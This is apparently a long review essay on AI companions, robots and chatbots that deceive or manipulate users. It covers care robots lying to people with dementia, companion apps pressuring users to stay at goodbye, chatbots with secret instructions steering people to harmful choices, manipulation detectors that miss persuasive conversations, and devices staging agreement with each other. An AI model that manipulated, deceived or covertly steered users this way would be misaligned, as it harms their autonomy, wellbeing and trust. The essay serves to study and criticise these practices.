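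This is a strong argument against insisting on the bare truth, but a weaker one for the robot's answer. A carer can respond to the longing behind the question without lying or being cruel, by asking what Steven was like. "Home soon" may keep Maria waiting at the door or make her refuse to eat until he comes. A good carer would notice and try something else, whereas a robot with a fixed script could repeat the line for months. Some professionals dislike taking part in even milder illusions. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, a self-described "unbelievably honest doctor" worried that using robots somehow deceived people.

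The argument also covers fewer cases than companion makers might want. Maria asked a question and could not retain the true answer, and the lie was meant only to spare her pain. That excuse does not extend to a robot telling the widower that his sister is worried, because he has asked nothing, can remember a true answer, and is being steered into doing something.

### Permission in advance

A user might try to solve the problem by telling the machine, "Mislead me if it helps." This may work well for the hand robot. In *Visual-Feedback Distortion in a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment*, Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006) found that the changes in movement persisted even when they warned people that the display might be distorted.

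In *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait*, Kim and Mugisha (2014) tested whether distorted feedback changes how people walk even when they know about the distortion. Nine healthy people walked on a treadmill while two bars on a screen showed the lengths of their left and right steps. The researchers told them that the right bar would be too tall and asked them to keep walking naturally. Even so, at the largest distortion, which made the right bar 16% too tall, their left steps became about 4% longer than their right ones, and they were not aware of the change. The effect was smaller than in an earlier group who knew nothing about the distortion, though the two experiments used somewhat different procedures.

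Both results undermine the usual excuse for secrecy. If false feedback still works on people who know about it, a therapist has little reason not to ask permission first. A patient who says yes has agreed to the method as well as the goal, and to not knowing how large the distortion is at any moment.

Permission works there because the body responds to the screen without the person first judging it, but a lie about the world works only if the person believes it. If the widower has authorised his robot to invent messages from his sister, he will wonder whether she really said whatever it reports. The invented messages will lose their effect, and so will the real ones. General permission would therefore mostly make the robot less useful to him.

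Narrow deceptions are therefore the best candidates for permission. Shim and Arkin's participants were undecided about robot deception in general, rating the statement that a robot may misrepresent information to help people at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their acceptance rose slightly when the researchers named a specific setting. A patient could reasonably agree to six weeks with a distorted force display if a therapist could see the true figures and she was promised them afterwards. She would also need to know whether anyone profits from the distortion.

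Dementia makes advance permission more attractive but also more doubtful. A woman could write down, while she is well, whether she wants comforting lies later. That would be much better than guessing, since the Oregon survey suggests that many guesses would be wrong. But some respondents found it impossible to predict how they would feel, and 16 of those who left comments in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* expected that they would not care by then. If a woman who refused all lies later weeps every evening for her dead husband, her carers have to choose between following her earlier wishes and relieving her present distress. A robot that strictly followed her instructions would put her earlier wishes first without weighing her distress.

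### When the user finds out

Asking permission to lie can itself make people trust a robot less. In one experiment reviewed by Melo Cruz and colleagues, a robot lost people's trust merely by suggesting that it could lie, although they never saw whether it did. In most of the studies the review cites, people who knew that a robot had deceived them thought worse of it, trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. In one study, however, discovering the deception made no difference to how people dealt with the robot.

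Even a harmless joke can make people trust a robot less. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested a robot that teased people while handing something over, the way some street vendors pretend to give a customer a cone and then pull it away. People enjoyed this more than a straight handover and rated the robot slightly more competent. But they also rated it much less reliable and less safe, and less benevolent too, which would be a problem for a companion that gives medical reminders.

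Most of these experiments were brief encounters, and a user who has lived with a robot for a year might forgive it more easily, or feel more betrayed. A companion's lies are also unusually easy to uncover. If the robot gets the widower to ring his sister by telling him she is worried, she will probably say that she was not. He then has good reason to doubt the robot the next morning, when it tells him truthfully that he has not taken his heart pill.

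## Chatbots that delay goodbyes and chatbots that recommend human company

ElliQ and Hyodol mostly steer people towards something other than the machine, such as a meal, a walk or a relative. A chatbot can also influence whether its user stops talking to it. Several popular companion apps pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, want their general-purpose chatbots to encourage people who rely on them to stay in touch with friends and family.

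### Replies to a goodbye

A goodbye is commercially useful because it shows that a user is about to leave. Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, studied these goodbyes with two colleagues. Between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye explicitly, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half do so after a long conversation, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). These users could leave faster by closing the app, but they treat it as politely as they would a person.

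The team then tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness.

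The five apps that used such tactics averaged 37.4%. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 43% across six apps. Leaving out Flourish, which scored zero, raised the later average from about 31%, so something else must explain the drop from 43%. Presumably the team also revised which replies it counted as manipulative.

The researchers distinguished six tactics. The most common, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and another fifth pressed for an answer with questions like "Why? Are you going somewhere?" In 16%, the companion offered a reward for staying, such as a selfie it had just taken. In 13%, or one goodbye in twenty across the five apps, it wrote as though it could stop the user from leaving,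 for example by grabbing an arm. In 3%, it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some replies combined two tactics.

The test used simulated users on real apps, so the percentages do not show how often actual customers get such replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some of those may be possessive because someone wrote them that way. But the replies came after only four messages, so the companions could not have been responding to a long relationship. The pressure to stay seems to be part of how these products normally behave.

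Nobody outside the companies knows why these chatbots delay goodbyes. The replies could come from instructions that a developer wrote, from training that rewarded long conversations, or from a model imitating clingy lovers in fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the designers know how common the replies are. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so it is unclear whether all of these replies qualify.

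### How long people stay

To test whether the tactics work, the team ran three preregistered experiments, with the analysis plan published beforehand. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then saw a notice that their required time was over and sent a farewell, as instructed. Jessie replied with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

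The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds before leaving (average) | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
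| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five lines kept people chatting longer than the ordinary farewell did. The Harvard Gazette reports this effect for all six tactics, but the team did not test the sixth, which is to ignore the goodbye. The most effective line by far used a tactic the researchers call fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

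It also produced the study's best-known result, that manipulative replies increase use after the goodbye up to 14-fold. That figure is for the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the original number. The increase in time was about fivefold. The effect was small in absolute terms, since the average person stayed about a minute and a half and sent three or four messages. An ordinary farewell leaves almost nothing to reply to, so any line that invited an answer would have looked powerful by comparison.

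The researchers told the participants to say goodbye, and people with their own reasons to leave might be harder to delay. But a companion app can try to delay a user every evening, and a minute and a half a day adds up to about nine hours a year.

In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for five or 15 minutes and then received either the ordinary farewell or the promise of one more thing. They rated their enjoyment at about 57 out of 100 in both cases, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed, but the promise raised their curiosity from about 51 to 68. It worked equally well after five minutes and 15, so it does not require the user to have formed much of a bond.

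The harsher lines kept people typing partly by making them angry. Angry participants sent more messages and wrote more words, but anger did not explain how long they stayed. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line. Users repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of them and answered politely in 43%. One person whom Jessie had seized by the arm asked whether it was a threat, and another offered to come back after eight o'clock.

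### What a learning system would make of this

If a user replies to complain, a company that measures engagement by counting messages will count the complaint as engagement. If the software learned from that count, as the widower's robot learned from the times he said yes, it would rank the message promising one more thing first and the one about grabbing the user's arm second.

A more careful company might subtract points for lines that make people want to leave the app for good. The grabbed-arm line and the plea would then score badly. The plea held people for the shortest time of the five lines but raised the wish to quit from 46 to 70. Readers were also much more inclined to warn others about an app that used either line, and more inclined to think its maker deserved to be sued. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies that earn money from engagement should seriously consider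 whether to keep using these tactics, or at least use only some of them.

That last suggestion is awkward because the company's interest and the user's interest diverge here. The promise of one more thing held people longest, but readers wanted to quit no more than they did after an ordinary farewell. Subtracting for annoyance would therefore remove the tactics that users resent and leave the most effective one. The ratings come from people imagining an app they had never used, and they might change with long exposure. For example, users may get tired of hearing "one more thing" every night for a month.

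### Why curiosity is harder to recognise than guilt

A companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay makes an obvious demand. It also claims to have feelings, and the user can ask whether a program could have them and why they should determine when she goes to bed. About a fifth of the users who kept writing after the plea objected, and one replied that Jessie would stop existing once that user left.

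Users have less to object to when a chatbot promises one more thing. Friends often remember something at the door, and most people who say "before you go" do have something to tell. The user also experiences the pull as her own curiosity, whereas guilt feels like something the other party is doing to her. All of those who wrote back after this line showed curiosity, typically by asking what Jessie wanted to say, and only 4% objected to it. De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation.

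Readers in the last experiment rated all five lines, including the promise of one more thing, as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the announcement of an online talk by De Freitas, people who perceive a manipulative intention are also less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Recognising the tactic therefore seems to give some protection, which supports Susser and colleagues' view that hiding an influence helps make it effective.

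On Noggle's account, the promise is manipulation if the companion has nothing to tell the user and makes something up once she agrees to stay, because it has given her a false belief and made her curious on the basis of it. If the companion has found the recipe she asked for an hour ago, her curiosity is justified and the promise isn't manipulation.

A warm reply can be just as hard to see through. A good host might tell a departing guest, "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" The line pays the user a small compliment, so leaving after it feels rude, and more than half of those who kept writing after it did so politely. But the host has enjoyed that particular guest's company, whereas the researchers had Jessie say the same sentence to everyone in the group.

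Knowing that the companion is a machine may not help much. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know this but still respond socially. Karpas compares companion apps with the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with an animated creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults looked after the creature even though they knew it was not alive.

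Guilt may still influence people more than these experiments suggest. It did not explain any of the extra messages or time, but the researchers expected this because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. Some Hyodol owners have lived with their doll for months, and one felt uneasy about leaving it at home. The participants in the experiments were also in their forties on average, and probably few were as isolated as the people who receive companion robots from welfare offices.

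General-purpose chatbots have also used a mild form of the curiosity tactic. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". The company presented this as an improvement in tone. A teaser at the end of an answer about tax is less serious than a romantic companion chatbot delaying a goodbye, but it works in the same way, by withholding something the chatbot could have told the user.

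### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which it revises every few months. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which requires the assistant to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. The assistant may not enter into any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with people. The notes on later revisions describe new guidance about teenagers, most recently in August 2026, but no change to this rule for adults.

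Two examples show how OpenAI wants the rule to work. In the first, a user is developing romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks whether that is all right. In the approved reply, the chatbot treats the feelings as natural, and as harmless if they don't make the user withdraw from other relationships. In the reply that breaks the rule, it returns the affection and tells the user not to worry about other people, because it sees her "like they never could." In the second, a user is thinking of cutting off all their friends. In the approved reply, the chatbot accepts that a short break may help, warns that seeing nobody could make the loneliness worse, and suggests telling the friends how the user feels.

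The section has "root" authority, the highest level in the document, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models are supposed to be able to switch it off. That could matter for companion products, since one version of Hyodol ran on ChatGPT. It would also apply to Jessie, the needy companion that asked one departing user, "Don't I matter to you at all?" The researchers had little trouble getting GPT-4 to play Jessie in May 2025, five months before OpenAI added the section.

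OpenAI has also committed, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, because an hour spent learning Spanish is no cause for concern. But it leaves the company to judge which hours benefit the user, and an hour of companionship is among the hardest to classify.

Anthropic relies more on the user's own view. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out how the company wants its chatbot Claude to think and behave. Claude should not encourage people to use it or depend on it more than is good for them, and reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it, but should also show that it wants the person to have other good sources of support.

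The two policies would usually lead to similar replies. They could differ for someone like Bang Chun-ja, the Hyodol owner who prefers her doll to people because people have hurt her. If she still preferred the doll after calm reflection, her preference would carry considerable weight under Anthropic's test. OpenAI's rule protects her desire for human company even against a chatbot relationship that she has chosen and is happy with. The rule restrains the chatbot and does not force her to see anyone, but she cannot opt out of its paternalistic aim.

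According to The Decoder, Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a training rule that can backfire. The company worries that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person will learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

### How the advice sounds, and how users have taken it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks the user and says it is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them. It points out that people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier.

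That question might reveal something useful, such as a fear of boring people. It also gives the user something to answer, so the reply invites another message to the chatbot while recommending human company. This is not a trick, since the user was not trying to leave, but a company that judged its chatbot by the number of messages would not object to it either.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It says an update in October 2025 led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies about this and other sensitive subjects were desirable.

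OpenAI has also added what it calls gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which a few laws now require of companion chatbots. A break reminder is close to the widower's plain request, because its purpose is obvious and the user can ignore it. But it is based on the length of a session, so a user may get the same reminder after three hours of work on a spreadsheet as after three hours of confiding in a chatbot at night.

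There is only indirect evidence of how users feel about these practices. In March 2026 OpenAI released an update that it said directly reflected user feedback and cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupted conversations. People had evidently grown impatient with cautious replies, but the release notes don't specifically mention advice about friends. Losing a familiar model has provoked louder protests. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users wrote that they had lost a friend. The company brought it back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests show how attached some users were. Critics of companion AI will see that attachment as a reason for the rule, while many of the users will see it as a reason to leave them alone.

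### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published two linked studies on whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

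The randomly assigned chat modes and conversation types made only modest differences. People who used voice at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than open-ended ones did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

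The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others, whatever the format or topic. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it. Heavy use may have left less time for other people, or people who were having a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more, and both could easily be true. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better or worse off without one.

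Phang and colleagues, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined the same trial with an automated analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of people, and very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's later estimate that only a small fraction of users are strongly attached, so an average over all users can look reassuring even when a few are doing badly.

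Neither study tested the effect of advising users to see other people. The trial varied the voice and the topic. OpenAI reports an 80% fall in unsatisfactory replies, but this measures whether replies follow the company's guidelines, not whether users then contact other people more often.

A chatbot company could test the effect of recommending human company more easily than a robot maker could, much as Meta tested which version of its chatbot received more hearts. It could give some consenting users a chatbot that encourages human contact and others an equally kind one that doesn't mention it, then ask both groups a month later whom they had seen. The encouragement might have little effect, because most lonely people already know that company would do them good and may instead lack confidence, transport or anyone to ring.

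### The same bond, used in two directions

Users give more weight to what a chatbot says if they like it, both when it pleads with them to stay and when it suggests ringing a sister. The two differ most clearly in who benefits. Luria defines a "dark pattern", or manipulative design, as any interaction that nudges the user in a way that puts the company's interest first. By that definition, delaying goodbyes is a dark pattern wherever a company earns money from longer use, because users stay without enjoying themselves more.

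A chatbot's developer can also benefit when the chatbot recommends human company, because the advice can protect the developer from blame if a user becomes dependent. But that benefit mostly depends on users being better off, or at least not coming to obvious harm, whereas the developer gains from a delayed goodbye even if the user gets nothing from it.

The two kinds of chatbot also differ in how open they are about their aims. In OpenAI's sample reply, the chatbot states its aim for the user and gives reasons she can reject. OpenAI has also published the rule behind the reply, although few users will have read it. A companion chatbot that delays a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell her does not disclose that the aim is to keep her in the conversation.

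A chatbot's aim can be good without its method being open, and vice versa. A chatbot could tell the widower that it would be terribly disappointed if he didn't see his sister on Sunday. He would benefit, but the chatbot would be using the same method as the sad robot, and Noggle would object to it for the same reason. A companion could also ask openly to continue: "I can explain the rest now or tomorrow, whichever suits you." Its maker would gain from a longer session, but the user would know what was on offer and could put it off without missing anything.

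### When good advice feels like rejection

The most serious objection to recommending human company is that a lonely person may hear it as a dismissal. Someone who admits that she prefers talking to a chatbot has often had bad experiences with people. If the chatbot answers that she deserves connection with others, she may conclude that she is too demanding even for a machine. The advice also assumes that she has people to turn to. If an 83-year-old has outlived her friends, suggesting that she call one only reminds her that they are dead.

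OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk. The sample reply begins by thanking the user and tells her that the chatbot can be there whenever she wants to talk. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to change the subject or quit in conversations about mental health. The approved reply to the user who has given up on friends takes the disappointment seriously before suggesting anything. These precautions may well be enough for a first conversation. But by the tenth time she mentions her loneliness, she will probably hear the same gentle suggestion as a script and its warmth as an attempt to soften a refusal.

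Defenders of the advice can reply that silence also affects users, because a companion that is always patient and available, and never mentions anybody else, makes it easy to let other relationships lapse. A good friend would bring the subject up at some point, even if it briefly hurt the user's feelings. This argument is strong for users who still have people to lose, but weaker for those who have nobody. The useful help for them is practical, such as finding out when the lunch club meets or working out what to say to a neighbour. A chatbot can give that help without telling them they ought to have more friends.

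The timing of a suggestion to seek human company could also matter. In the middle of a confession, "have you thought of calling someone?" can sound like an attempt to end the conversation. Once the user has said goodbye, the suggestion can't seem like a way of sending her away. If she mentions that she is leaving to meet her daughter, the chatbot can wish them both a pleasant evening and say nothing more.

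## Hidden aims and several machines acting together

A companion chatbot that delays a goodbye may have a hidden aim, a goal that a system pursues in a conversation without telling the user. Researchers have given ordinary chatbots secret instructions to test how far such aims can influence people. Others have tested whether several machines influence a person more than one does. In the widower's kitchen, one undisclosed program directs a robot, a speaker and a fridge, so the case involves both a hidden aim and several machines.

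### Chatbots with secret instructions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to work through imaginary situations with a chatbot's help. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others considered emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be to buy a cheap device with a costly subscription, or to cope by taking all the blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

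The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and given the person's personality scores. The first simply tried to help. The second had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same instructions and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
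|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional troubles: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional troubles: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional troubles: people who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

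For purchases, the paper's abstract puts harmful switches with the helpful chatbot at 35.8% instead of 28.3%, but the gap is large either way. At least three quarters of the people in every group called their chatbot helpful. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

Giving the chatbot a list of tactics barely changed what people chose, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Even the chatbot without the list had instructions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, although it needed no expert guidance on how to exploit them.

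People were less easily swayed in the emotional conversations, which are closer to what a companion does all day, but they were also less likely to notice the steering. The chatbot with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In the emotional conversations, it tried to make the person feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in only 5%, so a user watching for guilt trips would have missed most of the steering.

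The study excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to steer. It also revealed the chatbot's aim only at the end, so it can't show whether an earlier warning would have helped.

Shen and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with a chatbot for five to ten exchanges. Before and after, they rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Someone who felt lonely, for example, rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

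Some of the chatbots were neutral, some had a harmful hidden aim, and some had a hidden aim meant to help the user. This last group is the nearest parallel to a care robot designed to help its user. Like the harmful chatbots, they were instructed to steer the user secretly and were allowed to use guilt, fear and flattery.

Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot. Giving the chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. Participants also rated how manipulative their chatbot had been, but the paper does not report those ratings. They learned about the hidden aim only afterwards, so this study did not test disclosure either.

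Shen and colleagues then tested whether four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion could identify the conversations that had changed people's minds. Scores for manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to how far beliefs had moved, and a general persuasiveness score was only weakly related (a correlation of 0.14). A company that screened its companion's replies for manipulative wording could therefore miss the conversations that influence users most.

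### Telling people while it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), a team that included four of the same researchers, later tested live disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used an interface called DISARM.

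After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a small tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, showing whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users who opened a tagged reply saw the phrase that used the tactic highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

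People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while those with DISARM moved 3.3. Without the labels, people mostly trusted the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its good intentions 5.0 on average, while those who saw the labels rated them 3.5.

Even with the labels, many people went along with the chatbot. Four in ten of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged its motives. They were much more likely to dispute what it had said or ask for something more specific. The labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than they lowered people's intention to act on its advice.

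Every chatbot in this experiment was manipulative, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants may have stopped believing anything the chatbot told them. That would be sensible in the experiment but dangerous at home, where some of the robot's reminders are true and important.

The labels also came from the chatbot's own plan. The researchers had it choose a tactic and aim before writing each reply, and DISARM read that choice. An outside inspector would have only the conversation. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The maker of a companion could label the product's tactics much more reliably, but makers with something to hide have the least reason to do so.

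Another experiment found no benefit from disclosure. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was always better. The better fund was not immediately obvious, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), and participants earned more if they chose well. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote one fund also swayed people, but less.

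The difference may have arisen because the bank's customers learned only that the adviser had an interest, whereas DISARM's users saw which phrase was pressuring them and why. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a line about insurers' payments in a companion robot's terms of use would do little to protect anyone, and a note beside the reminder itself might do more.

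Greubel and colleagues also report the best result for defenders of kind steering: people who trusted a well-instructed chatbot made far better choices than they would have alone. But the user has no easy way to tell whether the instructions are good, and they can change after he buys the product, for example through a software update. A man who has learned over a year to trust his robot about lunch will probably still trust it when its maker starts using it to promote a brand of soup.

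### Three robots around a table

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but each participant sat among actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer before he spoke. When they did, participants went along with them about a third of the time.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots. Of their 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 sat with three human actors and 20 sat with three small humanoid robots. The human actors made people less accurate, and 83% of the resulting mistakes matched the actors' answer. The robots had no detectable effect.

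Children aged seven to nine reacted differently. Of the 43 children, 21 worked alone and 22 sat with the robots. Those with the robots made more mistakes when the robots were wrong, and 74% of these mistakes matched the robots' answer. When the robots answered correctly, these children did at least as well as those working alone, so distraction alone does not explain the mistakes. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. They add that this would still be a kind of pressure, because almost every robot has an owner.

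*Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) found that adults do follow robots in some circumstances. Thirty adults, mostly students and local residents, played a card game with three snowman-shaped robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the player heard a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings best represented it. Half of the players then saw which cards the robots had picked, and everyone could change their answer before learning the correct one. In six of the twenty rounds, all three robots picked the same card, which differed from the player's. In those rounds, players who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card 29% of the time, compared with 6% for players who didn't see them.

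The difference between the two studies probably comes from the task. Anyone can see which lines match, so an adult who agreed with the robots would have had to deny clear evidence to fit in. Psychologists call this normative conformity, and adults seem to feel little need to fit in with small robots. Choosing the drawing that best represents irony is a matter of judgment, so three matching answers look like useful information, and following the group for that reason is called informational conformity. In the one round where all the players found the same card convincing, none of them switched, although the robots disagreed. Most players who saw the robots' choices said they had switched because they thought the robots, or the majority, knew better. None of them gave peer pressure as the reason, although they reported feeling more pressure than the other players.

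Most of what a care robot recommends is more like the card game than the lines, because the user can't easily check it. The widower, for example, can't easily tell whether he is eating enough or whether his sister would welcome a call.

The players also learned from the robots' mistakes. After following the robots to a correct answer, they followed them again in 55% of the next such rounds, compared with only 29% after a wrong answer. But the game revealed the correct card at the end of every round. At home, the widower will find out fairly soon whether his sister wanted a call, but he may never learn whether he needed a bigger lunch. He could therefore keep trusting advice about food without evidence that it is good.

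Neither study provides much evidence about older people, because the adults averaged 31 years old in one and 27 in the other. Someone with dementia may be unsure of the answer even to an obvious question, and could then follow robots where these younger adults resisted.

### Several chatbots and one person

Newer studies use chatbots instead of robots. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Participants knew they were talking to AI. Every group heard the same arguments in the same order, so the only difference was whether one chatbot made them all or several took turns.

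Three chatbots that disagreed with a participant moved that person's opinion about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale. A single chatbot moved opinions slightly the other way. Five chatbots had no more effect than three, and some people in that group pushed back. The effect also varied by topic, and the number of chatbots made no difference to opinions about self-driving cars. Each group had about 30 people, so these findings need repeating. Still, participants who heard several chatbots reported more pressure to agree, although one chatbot could have told them everything they heard.

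In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied questions that have right answers. In an online experiment, 348 people used short profiles to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. Each system was right 70% of the time.

People did slightly better with three advisers than with one. In the income task, their final answers were right about 74% of the time with three and 71% with one. Five advisers brought no further gain. The advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes, which would limit how much an extra adviser could help.

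Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer and then faced a wrong majority kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three systems disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one agreed. In the other two tasks, the rate rose from 42% to 75% and from 32% to 65%. Asch similarly found that a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity in groups of people. Unanimous advisers were also better at correcting participants who had started out wrong. When five systems split three to two, people became confused and their accuracy did not improve.

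A group of machines can also influence someone without advising him directly. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a conversation in which a second AI agent sits on the user's side and is itself persuaded, to make the user more inclined to follow. It cites earlier work in which people who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed their view of a topic more than people the robot addressed directly. In the widower's kitchen, the robot might suggest soup and the speaker might reply that this was a good idea. If one program wrote both lines, the speaker's agreement would be staged, and the widower would have no reason to give it any weight.

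### How household machines could coordinate

Household devices could work together in several ways, none of which requires secrecy. The simplest is a shared profile. The robot records that the widower skipped lunch, the speaker adds that he played sad songs, and the fridge can read both entries. Each device still selects its own actions, but it can use information that he gave or showed only to another device.

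Alternatively, one planner could control all the devices, which is how the shared plan in his kitchen works. The planner would receive a goal, such as getting him to eat by two o'clock, and break it into steps. The speaker might play a song at half past twelve, the fridge might show a picture of soup ten minutes later, and the robot might speak only if he had not got up by one. The planner could then record what worked and change the order the next day.

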